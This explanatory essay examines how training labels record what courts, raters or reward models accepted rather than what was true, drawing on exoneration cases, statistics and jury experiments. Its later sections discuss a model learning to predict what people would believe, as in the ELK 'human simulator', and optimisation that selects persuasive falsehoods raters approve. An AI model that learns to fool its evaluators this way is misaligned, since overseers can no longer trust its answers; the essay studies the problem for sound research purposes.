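# When training labels record what an adjudicator accepted rather than what was true

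## What a verdict records, and when that differs from the truth

Machine-learning models often learn from cases that somebody has already judged. A court convicts a defendant, an agency grants a claim, or a paid worker marks one chatbot answer as better than another, and the decision enters a dataset as the correct answer. The person or body who decides is the adjudicator, and a label that records the decision is a verdict label. It shows that the adjudicator accepted a claim. The claim is often true, but adjudicators make mistakes. Some of those mistakes come from presentation, which means features of a case that affect belief but have no bearing on the truth, such as a witness's coached confidence. An adjudicator who is easily swayed by presentation has high persuadability, and a model that learns from that adjudicator's decisions may learn what persuades the adjudicator.

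Michael McKelvey's conviction clearly shows how a verdict can differ from the truth. On 22 June 2009, police in Houston, Texas, arrested McKelvey, who was 20, and seized a substance that tested positive for cocaine in a field test, a quick chemical check that officers run on the spot. Three days later, McKelvey pleaded guilty to felony possession and received six months in the county jail. On 19 August, the police laboratory tested the substance and found no drug in it. The conviction nonetheless stood until June 2016, when the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals vacated it (Possley, 2016). Prosecutors dismissed the charge that July.

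Anyone who assembled a dataset of Houston drug cases in, say, 2012 would have found "guilty" in McKelvey's file. The entry correctly recorded his conviction, even though the substance was not cocaine.

A label is the value that a model should output for a given example. Here, each example pairs a description of a case (the charge, the police report, the defendant's record) with a label of 1 for guilty or 0 for not guilty. Fitting the model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are as close as possible to the labels. With plenty of data and a standard scoring rule, the best output for any description is the share of such cases labeled 1. If 90 of 100 files with a positive field test and a quick plea are labeled guilty, the model's output for the next such file should be about 0.9, regardless of whether the laboratory later finds cocaine in 90 of those 100 samples or in 60.

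In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use Y* for what people care about but cannot observe directly, and Y for the recorded stand-in that a model predicts. Their examples include re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending and the cost of medical care as a stand-in for medical need. They rightly object that researchers tend to grade models by accuracy on Y and treat Y as ground truth. This hides the gap between Y and Y*, because if the test set also consists of verdicts, a model that outputs "guilty" for McKelvey is scored as correct.

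### From accusation to appeal

At each stage of an American criminal case, someone decides whether the accusation meets a standard that changes as the case proceeds. An arrest needs probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. A field drug test is enough for that, although University of Michigan Law School's *Drug Cases 2016* describes the kits as notoriously unreliable and lists sweets, soap and cat litter among the things they have misidentified as drugs. A prosecutor then decides whether the evidence can support a charge. If the case goes to trial, the jury or judge must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This standard is demanding, but it applies only to the evidence the two sides managed to present. An acquittal means that the prosecution did not meet it, so an acquittal is even weaker evidence of what happened than a conviction is.

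When a defendant pleads guilty, there is no trial. The judge checks that the defendant understands the plea and enters it willingly, but nobody is cross-examined about the chemical evidence. Courts do not admit field tests as evidence, but University of Michigan Law School notes that a positive result may convince an innocent defendant that conviction is certain and that pleading guilty is the better deal. A test that a jury would never have heard about can therefore still lead to a conviction. The resulting label records something closer to a bargain than a finding, but it reads "guilty", just as it would after a conviction at trial.

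Appeals mostly don't check whether a verdict matches what happened. Appellate courts "do not retry cases or hear new evidence", according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website; they review whether the proceedings were fair and whether the trial court applied the law correctly. Maryland Courts warn people considering an appeal that the appellate court will not try to determine whether a witness lied. The prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal, so a wrong "not guilty" stays in the data permanently.

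Garrett's *Judging Innocence* examines the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after conviction, 133 of whom had written rulings from their appeals and later challenges. Courts had reversed 14 percent of those 133 convictions before DNA testing exonerated the defendant. Excluding death-penalty cases, the figure was 9 percent, compared with 10 percent in a matched group of rape and murder cases without DNA testing. Courts referred to the defendant's guilt in half of the 133 cases and called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" in 10 percent.

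Eleven of the eighteen reversals rested on claims about unreliable evidence, so appellate judges do sometimes examine the facts closely. The sample also makes the courts look worse than they are, because it excludes innocent people who were freed on an early appeal and never needed a DNA test. Still, innocence gave these defendants no visible advantage on appeal.

Review stops for nearly all cases at the federal courts of appeals, which handle more than 50,000 cases a year, according to U.S. Courts. The Supreme Court hears fewer than 100 of them. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a 1953 opinion, quoted by the law blog Appellate Law NJ, that the Court was "infallible only because we are final" and that reversal by a higher court does not prove that justice was better done. Another layer of review adds another adjudicator's opinion, but it adds an independent check only if someone brings in evidence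 about the truth that did not pass through the adjudicator being tested, as the Houston laboratory did.

When such evidence leads to an official clearing, the result is an exoneration. *Interpreting Registry Data*, the guide to the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of these cases, lists the conditions. The person must have been relieved of all the consequences of the conviction. In addition, either an authorised official must have declared the person innocent, or the person must have received a full pardon, an acquittal or a dismissal after new evidence of innocence emerged. If the person pleaded guilty, evidence counts as new only if neither the defendant nor the court knew of it at the time of the plea. The evidence need not be the stated reason for the official act.

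So an exoneration is also an adjudicator's decision. NYU School of Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026), a conversation with two lawyers who have run conviction integrity units (teams that re-examine past convictions, usually inside a prosecutor's office), notes that the term has no universal definition. It discusses a court that faulted a district attorney's office for giving the "false impression" that all its cases were exonerations, when the people who got relief were not always innocent. A researcher who replaces the label "guilty" with "exonerated" usually gets closer to the truth, but the new label still records what an adjudicator decided. McKelvey's case is so clear because of the laboratory result.

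### Three things a label can be for

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle uses judges and baseball umpires to show that one utterance can be both a factual claim and a declaration, which creates the status it announces. "You are guilty" claims that the defendant committed the crime, and that claim may be false. It also makes the defendant legally guilty whatever the facts, just as appointing a chairman makes someone chairman. Institutions need verdicts to be declarations so that argument can end and the defendant can be jailed or released. Because a verdict is still a factual claim, Searle observes, a judge or jury can lie in giving one, while someone who declares war cannot lie in doing so.

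The same label might serve three different training targets. The first is the fact, such as whether a person possessed cocaine. The second is a forecast of what the court will decide. A defence lawyer advising a client on a plea offer needs that forecast to reflect the court's prejudices and bad habits, so a model that corrected for the court's mistakes would serve the lawyer worse. The third is the decision as authority, which determines who stands convicted in law. A prison needs to know this, and for the prison the court's order settles it.

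The accuracy of McKelvey's label depends on which of these readings is used. As a statement of fact, it was always wrong. As a record of what a Harris County court did with a positive field test and a quick plea, it has been accurate since 2009. As a statement of legal status, it was correct until June 2016 and has been wrong since. Anyone cleaning a dataset has to choose one of these readings before calling the label an error or removing it.

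The lawyer's tool is therefore still a good product for forecasting verdicts, even if many convictions are wrongful. The problem arises when someone uses a model trained this way to determine who committed the crime. It still outputs a number between 0 and 1 beside the word "guilty", but that number estimates the probability that the court will convict rather than the probability that the defendant committed the crime. How far the two probabilities differ depends on what kind of mistakes the court makes.

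### Raters, reward models and training on human feedback

Courts are the most carefully documented adjudicators, but the common ones in current AI development are raters, who are people, or models standing in for people, that score or compare a model's outputs. Typically, a rater sees a prompt and two or more candidate answers and picks one according to an instruction, such as to prefer the more helpful or the less harmful answer. That choice becomes a verdict label. When several raters judge the same answers, the developer combines their judgments, often by majority vote. Unlike in court, no rules of evidence limit what may influence a rater, and most ratings have no equivalent of an appeal.

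Raters cannot score every answer that a model might produce, so developers train a reward model to predict how a rater would score an output. In the usual version, the reward model assigns each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers one to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 73 percent and a gap of 2 to about 88 percent. Developers fit the scores so that these predicted chances match the recorded picks. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If raters reliably pick true answers then true answers will score higher, and if raters also like long or confident answers, length and confidence will raise the score as well.

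In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, drop the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, and that nearly all of the same questions arise for them. Unlike the courtroom forecaster, which predicts verdicts without changing the cases, a model trained with RLHF is in the position of the advocate, because it produces new claims and training pushes them toward whatever the adjudicator accepts.

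Coyne finds three accounts in the technical literature of what raters' judgments are supposed to be, and developers rarely say which one they have in mind. On the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. A rater errs by departing from what the designers would have said, and the designers may freely overrule the rater. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system whose researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences and screened candidate raters partly by agreement with their own judgments. On the evidence model, ratings count because they carry information about something independent of the designers. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or an attitude in the community, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. On the authority model, ratings count because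 of who gives them. A representative group settles a question on which reasonable people disagree, and the developer has reason to comply even without thinking the group is correct.

These line up fairly well with the three uses of a verdict. Evidence about facts is meant to establish the fact, extension amounts to predicting somebody's decision, and authority works as it does in a court. (Coyne borrows from the political philosopher David Estlund the idea that juries have two claims to authority, because they track the truth and are selected by chance.) Evidence about community attitudes fits less well, because the opinion is itself the fact, so raters who are swayed by a polished tone have still reported their opinion accurately.

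In practice, a single rating mixes these targets. InstructGPT's instructions asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that raters cannot tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own sense of these words or the community's. Coyne proposes collecting a separate rating for each quality and using the evidence model for factual accuracy. That seems right, and it would show which labels are meant to track truth, but it would not ensure that they do. Coyne treats agreement among raters as a sign that they are converging on a real standard. This is reasonable when their mistakes are independent, but raters will also agree when they all find the same confident wrong answer convincing.

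### Two ways to count an adjudicator's mistakes

The question "How often do courts convict the innocent?" can be read in two ways, and the answers can be very different. The false-acceptance rate is the share of false claims that an adjudicator accepts, which for a court is the share of innocent defendants it convicts. The error share is the share of accepted claims that are false, which for a court is the share of convicted people who are innocent. Two hypothetical courts each hear 1,000 accusations and convict 95 percent of the guilty.

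| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| True accusations | 900 | 100 |
| False accusations | 100 | 900 |
| Guilty people convicted | 855 | 95 |
| Innocent people convicted | 20 | 45 |
| False-acceptance rate | 20% | 5% |
| Error share | 2.3% | 32% |

Court B is four times better at rejecting a false accusation, and its convictions are about fourteen times more likely to be wrong. The whole difference comes from what arrives at the door. In general, if p is the share of claims that are true, a the rate at which the adjudicator accepts true claims and f the false-acceptance rate, then

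error share = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + ap).

Juries can therefore be easy to fool even when the error share among real convictions is low, provided that police and prosecutors bring few false cases. Researchers who retest old convictions estimate the error share, because convictions are the files they have. Measuring the false-acceptance rate requires giving adjudicators claims already known to be false and counting how many they accept, which is possible in an experiment but very hard in a real court.

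In training data, the error share is the proportion of positive labels that are currently wrong. It can change even if the adjudicator doesn't. If false accusations rose from a tenth to half of Court A's caseload, and the same jurors kept making the same mistakes at the same rates, the error share would climb from 2.3 to 17 percent. A courthouse's mix of cases probably shifts slowly, but RLHF changes the mix on purpose, because each round of training alters the answers that raters and reward models evaluate next. An error share measured before training is therefore weak evidence about the answers the model gives afterward.

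## When a model trained on verdicts learns the judge instead of the facts

How far a model's scores drift from the truth depends on where the adjudicator's mistakes fall. Take a claim with features x, meaning everything about the case that the model receives as input. Let p(x) be the chance that the claim is true given those features. Let a(x) be the chance that the adjudicator accepts the claim if it is true, and b(x) the chance of acceptance if it is false. So b is the false-acceptance rate, now free to differ from one kind of case to another. An accepted claim is either true and accepted, with probability a(x)p(x), or false and accepted, with probability b(x)(1 − p(x)). Adding these gives

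P(accepted | x) = a(x)p(x) + b(x)(1 − p(x)).

A model fitted to verdict labels estimates the probability of conviction, which can be the same in very different courts. A score of 50 percent fits a flawless court where half the defendants are guilty. It also fits a court that convicts 60 percent of the guilty and 10 percent of the innocent, if 80 percent of its defendants are guilty, and a court that decides by coin toss when all its defendants are innocent. More verdicts of the same kind make the estimate more precise, but they don't show which court produced it.

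### Mistakes that leave the ranking intact

The harmless case is uniform error, where a and b are the same for every defendant. The formula then becomes a straight line:

P(accepted | x) = b + (a − b)p(x).

If a is greater than b, so that true claims have the better chance of acceptance, the line slopes upward. A case that is more likely to be true always gets a higher score, and the ranking survives. Anyone who knows a and b can also undo the distortion:

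p(x) = (P(accepted | x) − b) / (a − b).

If a court convicts 95 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent, a score of 72.5 percent from a model trained on its verdicts means a 70 percent chance of guilt, because (0.725 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.70. Without this correction, the scores can mislead anyone who uses a fixed cutoff. If a more cautious court convicts 60 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of the innocent, a defendant who is 80 percent likely to be guilty scores only 49 percent. If a court convicts the guilty and the innocent at the same rate, the labels carry no information about the truth, and if it convicts the innocent at a higher rate, a higher score means a lower chance of guilt.

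Machine-learning researchers call this pattern class-conditional noise. When there are only two possible labels, it is also called the two-coin model (*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, 2014). In this model, the adjudicator tosses one biased coin for true claims and another for false claims, and nothing else about the case affects either coin.

### A thousand defendants and a confident witness

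Suppose now that the court's errors depend on how confident the witness seems. Of 1,000 defendants, 800 are guilty. Half the guilty and half the innocent face a confident witness, and the rest face a hesitant one, so the witness's manner is unrelated to guilt. The court convicts 95 percent of guilty defendants who face a confident witness and 60 percent of those who face a hesitant one. For innocent defendants, the rates are 40 and 10 percent.

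| | Confident witness | Hesitant witness |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 400 | 400 |
| Innocent defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Guilty people convicted | 380 | 240 |
| Innocent people convicted | 40 | 10 |
| Share convicted, which is the model's score | 84% | 50% |
| Share actually guilty | 80% | 80% |
| Error share among convictions | 9.5% | 4% |

A model given the witness's manner outputs 84 percent for one group and 50 percent for the other. Both numbers are excellent forecasts of the verdict, but as estimates of guilt they would imply a 34-point difference between two groups that are guilty at the same rate.

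Convictions in the high-scoring group are also more likely to be wrongful, because a confident witness makes conviction four times as likely for an innocent defendant but only about 1.6 times as likely for a guilty one. If confidence multiplied both rates equally, the share of convictions that were wrongful would be the same in both groups, although the scores would still differ.

Once cases also differ in the strength of their evidence, the scores no longer rank them correctly by chance of guilt. With the same four conviction rates, a confident-witness case with a 40 percent chance of guilt scores 62 percent, higher than the 60 percent for a hesitant-witness case in which guilt is certain.

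The uniform correction does not fix these scores. Across all 1,000 defendants, the court convicts 77.5 percent of the guilty and 25 percent of the innocent. Using those averages in the correction gives a chance of guilt of 48 percent for the hesitant group and 112 percent for the confident group. The problem is visible here because a chance above 100 percent is impossible. If the witness's manner had a weaker effect, both corrected figures would stay below 100 percent and look reasonable.

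### What agreement among judges can and cannot reveal

An obvious response is to ask several judges and see where they agree. Mathematicians worked on this idea long before machine learning, using unusually good data from French criminal courts.

Poisson's *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837) used the French government's published trial counts. From 1825 to 1830, a jury of twelve could convict by seven votes to five. Juries convicted 61 percent of the accused in those years, including 7 percent of the accused by exactly that vote. In 1831 the law began to require at least eight votes to four. Poisson subtracted the seven-to-five convictions to get an expected rate of 54 percent, and the observed rate for 1831 was within half a point of that. In 1832, when juries could also find mitigating circumstances that reduced the penalty, the rate rose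 to 59 percent.

Under the old rule, about one conviction in nine rested on a bare majority. A year later, the same evidence and votes in those cases would have produced the training label "not guilty".

Poisson went further and tried to estimate how often juries were wrong. He used the overall conviction rate and the rate of seven-to-five convictions to solve for the chance that a juror votes correctly and the chance, before the trial, that a defendant is guilty. He got just under three quarters for the first and about 64 percent for the second. Among convictions by at least eight votes, he put the chance of error at a little under 2 percent for crimes against the person and about 0.2 percent for crimes against property.

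Poisson defined the errors in those figures by the strength of the evidence, not by whether the accused was innocent. He replaced "guilty" with "convictable", meaning that the evidence is strong enough for public safety to require a conviction. A conviction was erroneous if the evidence fell short of the level that jurors generally demand. Poisson thought that even fewer of the convicted were truly innocent, partly because few convictions drew public protest or a pardon. That is weak support, since an innocent person facing a very convincing case is unlikely to get either.

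The equations also have two solutions. A two-thirds prior chance of guilt, with jurors who are right three quarters of the time, produces exactly the same conviction rates as a one-third prior chance with jurors who are right one quarter of the time. Poisson chose the solution in which jurors are usually right for ordinary courts and the one in which they are usually wrong for the tribunals of the French Revolution, though the vote counts fit both solutions equally well in each case.

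Cournot (1843), in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, also separated the convictable from the guilty, and worked out how much agreement alone can reveal. If three judges are each right with probability v, independently of one another, they agree unanimously with probability u = v³ + (1 − v)³. Solving for v gives

v = 1/2 + 1/2 √((4u − 1) / 3).

Cournot discarded a second solution, with a minus sign, because it would mean that judges are usually wrong. The formula doesn't require knowing the right answer to any of the cases, and it works well even when the judges differ in skill. For judges who are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, it gives 69 percent, while the true average is 70.

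Estimating judges' accuracy from how often they agree depends on the assumption that they err independently. Cournot saw that some causes of error affect everyone who hears a case, and that these shared errors make judges look more accurate than they are. Where nobody can check the verdicts directly, he wrote, "nothing will warn the calculator" of the mistake.

For example, three judges who are each independently right 80 percent of the time all agree in 52 percent of cases, and from that rate the formula correctly estimates their accuracy at 80 percent. If a coached witness then fools all three in a fifth of the cases, and nothing else changes, their accuracy drops to 64 percent. But the formula's estimate rises to 85 percent, because the judges now agree in about 62 percent of cases.

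Cournot's remedy was to sort cases into categories within which the judges' errors are independent, then apply the formula to each. This lowers an inflated estimate provided the judges are right more often than not in every category, but in the example they aren't. Even if the cases were sorted perfectly, the judges would agree on every case in the coached-witness category, so the formula would give perfect accuracy there. The combined estimate would fall only from 85 to 84 percent.

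The modern version of this calculation dates from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) still counts their model among the most influential for combining labels from many people. A typical version starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater gives each label when the provisional answer is "true" and when it is "false". It uses those rates to recalculate the probable answer for every item, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

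This model improves on counting votes when some raters are careless and others are careful. But it assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. It also assumes that a rater's response depends on the item only through that label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out, which amounts to assuming uniform error. Presentation violates both assumptions because every rater reads the same polished answer. The model also still leaves a choice between two solutions. According to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014), researchers typically resolve it by assuming that raters are right at least half the time, individually or on average.

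Hiring more raters can make wrong labels more likely. If each rater independently has a 60 percent chance of accepting a convincing false answer, a majority of three accepts it 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. The larger panel measures more precisely what raters find convincing. Later experiments on jurors and raters measure how often people make such errors.

### Five ways a proxy label can go wrong

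A verdict label is one kind of proxy, or recorded stand-in. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of bias in such labels, and it helps to know which of them apply here. Outcome measurement error is a systematic gap between the label and the truth. The other four arise when an earlier decision affects the outcome that later enters the data:

- Intervention effects: a treatment improves a patient's health, so the records make a high-risk patient look safe.
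- Selective labels: re-arrest is observable only for defendants whom a judge released.
- Selection bias: past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so some groups are over- or under-represented among the recorded outcomes.
- Confounding: something missing from the data, such as a test result that only the doctor saw, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

For human ratings, only measurement error remains, because a rater's opinion of an answer cannot change whether the answer is true. Similarly, a jury's verdict cannot change whether a seized substance was soap or cocaine. But verdicts are still selective labels, because only charged cases receive them. If prosecutors mostly charge people when they have a confident witness, a model will have few cases with hesitant witnesses to learn from.

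Guerdan and colleagues also separate the measurement step, which assumes a link between the proxy and the truth, from the prediction step, which links the features to the proxy. Held-out data can test only the prediction step. One method in their survey tries to repair the measurement step by using experts' decisions as labels wherever the experts agree. That may help when the recorded outcome is a poor proxy and the experts have information missing from the data. But if the same presentation tends to sway all the experts, the method has Cournot's problem.

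### When more information makes the model worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that adding a feature can make a model worse at predicting the truth when its training label is a proxy. Developers usually include every feature they have, on the theory that useless ones do no harm. The theorem compares two models trained on the proxy, one using a set of features and the other using the same set plus one more. If the larger model's scores have zero or negative correlation with the truth when the original features are held fixed, the smaller model predicts the truth at least as well. It does strictly better if the extra feature changes the scores at all.

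The witness example meets this condition, because manner and guilt are unrelated. A model that cannot see the witness gives every defendant 67 percent, the overall conviction rate. Mean squared error, the average squared gap between a score and what happened (coded as 1 or 0), shows the trade:

| Mean squared error | Verdict | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the witness's manner | 0.221 | 0.177 |
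| Model with the witness's manner | 0.192 | 0.206 |

The extra feature improves prediction of the verdict by 0.029 and worsens prediction of guilt by the same amount. A developer who tests the model on held-out verdicts sees only the improvement. Hiding the witness also makes the error uniform again, so the correction now gives (0.67 − 0.25) / 0.525 = 0.80, the true share of guilty defendants.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use policing as their example. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, where it takes fewer offenses to build up that record. If the neighborhood has little effect on behavior, this person has probably offended less and will probably offend less in future, yet faces a higher chance of another arrest. In the researchers' simulation, adding neighborhood to the model always improved predictions of arrest, but it worsened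 predictions of behavior when the neighborhood's effect on behavior was small.

They then studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Nobody knows which of the people arrested later offended without being caught, so the researchers simulated those offenses under a range of assumptions, and which model did better depended on the assumption. Their health-care example has a measured outcome, although the data are synthetic, made to preserve the statistical patterns of real patient records. At every program size they tried, a model trained to predict medical costs from 128 measures of current health found more patients with high medical needs than a model that also used demographics and past costs, for a total of 150 predictors.

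Removing a feature is sometimes a mistake, because confident witnesses, for example, may be correct somewhat more often, and then their manner carries some information. It follows from the algebra in the proof that, with other features held fixed, including a yes-or-no feature improves squared error on the truth only if the real gap between the two groups is more than half the gap in the model's scores. With a 34-point gap in scores, the guilt rate would have to be more than 17 points higher for defendants with confident witnesses.

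If the errors in a label are unrelated to any feature, the usual advice to give the model more information holds. In practice it is hard to tell whether they are, because verdict labels don't show how a feature correlates with the truth. A misleading feature also may not be a separate column that can be deleted. A language model that reads a whole transcript picks up a witness's confidence from the same words that carry the evidence.

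### Reporting what is true or predicting what a person would believe

So far the model has not known what happened. A more capable model might work it out, but training may still not lead the model to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organization, explains why.

In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. A sufficiently good predictor must somehow represent whether the diamond is really there or whether someone has tampered with the camera, since this affects what the camera will show later. Developers then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They use the answers of people who have watched the video as labels.

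Two different kinds of reporter can do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Both give identical answers on easy cases, where people judge correctly. When tampering is good enough to fool the people watching, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

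If the people who supply the labels make systematic mistakes, the human simulator has lower training error than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. The simulator outputs P(accepted | x) from the acceptance formula, and the direct translator outputs the truth. Simulation has little advantage when the error is uniform, since the best available score is then just a rescaled probability of truth. It has a real advantage when the error depends on presentation. Even a model given the true guilt or innocence of all 1,000 defendants could reduce its squared error on the verdicts from 0.177 to 0.148 by also using the witness's manner.

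Christiano and colleagues think there is a deeper problem than bad labels. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would score equally well, and training might still produce the human simulator, perhaps because it is simpler. They are more hopeful about labeling errors, and suggest penalizing an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative. This would keep training from penalizing an honest answer over trivial differences in wording or judgment. It would help much less with confident mistakes, because someone thoroughly convinced by a coached witness will mark the honest answer as unambiguously wrong.

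Some other proposed repairs rewarded reporters whose answers vary more, in the hope that a direct translator's answers would respond to details that a human simulator ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick, more or less at random, a story consistent with the video. Its answers would vary a great deal but still ignore what the predictor represents. These counterexamples are built by hand, so they show that a training method can fail but not how often it would.

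### Why searching for high scores is worse than predicting them

The court convicts 50 innocent people among the 1,000 defendants whether or not anyone calculates a score, but acting on the scores can increase that number. If prosecutors replace every hesitant-witness case with a confident-witness case, and 80 percent of defendants are still guilty, total convictions rise from 670 to 840 and wrongful convictions from 50 to 80. Coaching the hesitant witnesses to sound confident would have the same effect.

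The diamond example has the same structure. The guarding system searches many possible actions for those whose predicted video people will rate highly. Actions that protect the diamond get a high rating, but so do actions that put a convincing picture in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues favor installing more sensors as a precaution but don't want to rely on them, because a stronger search may find a way to fool those too.

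Searching for high-scoring answers can also help, and usually should at first. As long as true claims are easier to accept than false ones, the search will mostly find true ones. But a few false claims are unusually persuasive. They are too rare to matter much on average, but a thorough search will find them.

In an invented example, half of a model's candidate answers are true, and raters accept each of these 90 percent of the time. Nearly all the rest are false and unconvincing, and raters accept each of them 10 percent of the time. One candidate in 200 is false but so well presented that raters accept it 99 percent of the time. The system generates some number of candidates, scores each by its exact chance of acceptance, and outputs the one with the highest score.

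| Candidates per question | Chosen answers that raters accept | Chosen answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% |
| 100 | 94% | 39% |
| 500 | 98% | 92% |

Choosing from ten candidates makes the system far more truthful, but choosing from 500 makes it almost always wrong, because the larger search nearly always finds one of the rare persuasive falsehoods. Raters' approval rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the approval rate would see steady progress.

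## Experiments on jurors and raters where the truth is known

In an experiment published in 1979, three psychologists staged the theft of a calculator in front of 127 students at the University of Alberta in Canada, then asked them to pick the thief from six photographs. They cross-examined 24 witnesses who had picked the right person and 18 who had picked the wrong one. Another 201 students acted as mock jurors and said whether they believed the identifications. Because the psychologists knew which identifications were wrong, they could directly measure the jurors' false-acceptance rate, meaning how often jurors believed a mistaken witness.

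Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979) report in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Juror Perceptions in Eyewitness Identification* that the jurors believed about 80 percent of the witnesses, close to the 74 percent of identifications that were correct. But the jurors could not tell which witnesses to believe. Their impressions of a witness's confidence accounted for half the variation in whether they believed the witness, and those impressions were unrelated to whether the witness was right.

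The style of questioning made some difference, according to *Mistaken identification*, Cutler and Penrod's (1995) survey of this research. When the examiner asked neutral questions, 76 percent of jurors believed an accurate witness and 86 percent believed a mistaken one. When the examiner asked leading questions, as lawyers usually do in cross-examination, 84 percent believed an accurate witness and 73 percent still believed a mistaken one.

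Wells and colleagues wondered whether jurors would still believe about 80 percent of witnesses if most of the witnesses were wrong. To test this, Lindsay, Wells and Rumpel (1981) staged thefts that were easy or hard to see, varying how long the thief was visible, whether he or she wore a disguise and whether he or she spoke with the witness. They then showed 96 mock jurors videotaped cross-examinations of eight accurate and eight mistaken witnesses from each viewing condition.

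| View of the thief | Identifications that were correct | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed | Implied error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 33% | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| Moderate | 50% | 66% | 66% | 50% |
| Good | 74% | 80% | 75% | 25% |

The last column applies the jurors' belief rates to the mix of right and wrong identifications that each condition produced. The jurors' judgments barely changed the share that were wrong, which was 67, 50 and 26 percent among all identifications and 66, 50 and 25 percent among those the jurors would believe.

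Jurors understood that a good view helps, but they gave it too little weight. Witnesses' accuracy rose by 41 percentage points between the poor and good viewing conditions, while jurors' overall belief in them rose by only 15. The witness's confidence explains part of this. When a witness seemed highly confident, about three quarters of jurors believed the identification regardless of the view. When a witness seemed less confident, belief rose from 47 percent after a poor view to 76 percent after a good one.

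### Coaching a witness who is already wrong

Preparing a witness for trial cannot change whether an earlier identification was correct, so any effect it has on jurors comes from how the witness testifies. Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay measured that effect in 1981, using 20 mock witnesses who had picked the culprit and 18 who had picked an innocent person. Before cross-examination, they told some of the witnesses what kinds of questions to expect, warned them that the defence lawyer would look for inconsistencies, and advised them to prepare.

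| Witness | Average confidence (out of 7) | Jurors who believed the witness |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no briefing | 5.25 | 40% |
| Accurate, briefed | 5.33 | 45% |
| Mistaken, no briefing | 3.83 | 44% |
| Mistaken, briefed | 6.08 | 73% |

This is the same presentation-dependent error as in the earlier example of a thousand defendants, but here the rates were measured on real people rather than invented. Briefing raised belief in accurate witnesses by 5 percentage points and belief in mistaken ones by 29. If a prosecutor called equal numbers of each, the share of believed witnesses who were mistaken would rise from 52 to 62 percent. Jurors suspected that more than a third of the witnesses had been coached, but their suspicions were unrelated to who had been briefed.

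The sample was small, and the overall effect of briefing on belief just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Why briefing helped the mistaken witnesses so much more is also unclear. Cutler and Penrod suggest that accurate witnesses were already near the top of the confidence scale, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the briefed mistaken witnesses averaged 6.08, well above the accurate ones.

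A later experiment changed witnesses' confidence more, with even less effort. In 1994, Luus and Wells used misleading lineup instructions to get pairs of witnesses to identify the wrong person, then gave each witness a false report of what the other had done. Witnesses told that their partner had picked the same person averaged 8.8 out of 10 in confidence, compared with 6.9 for those told nothing and 3.6 for those told that their partner had said the thief was absent. Retracting the report within two minutes had little effect. Witnesses told that their partner had agreed, and then that the partner had withdrawn the identification, still averaged 8.5. Although all the witnesses were wrong, a separate group of mock jurors rated their accuracy in nearly the same order as the witnesses had rated their own confidence.

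People also seem to underestimate how much these procedures matter. In another experiment, the culprit was missing from the lineup, and instructions that nudged witnesses toward choosing someone raised false identifications from 33 to 78 percent. Wells described the method to students, who predicted 18 percent without the nudge and 16 percent with it. Jurors may therefore give too little weight to a defence lawyer's explanation of what was wrong with a lineup.

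### When confidence is a good guide

Results like these encouraged people to distrust confident eyewitnesses too much. Gary Wells, who had led the 1979 study, later worked with the memory researcher John Wixted to correct this. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that confidence can be a reliable sign of accuracy under "pristine" conditions, which roughly means a fair lineup and a statement of confidence taken on the spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* presents their argument as a challenge to the view that eyewitness memory is inherently fallible.

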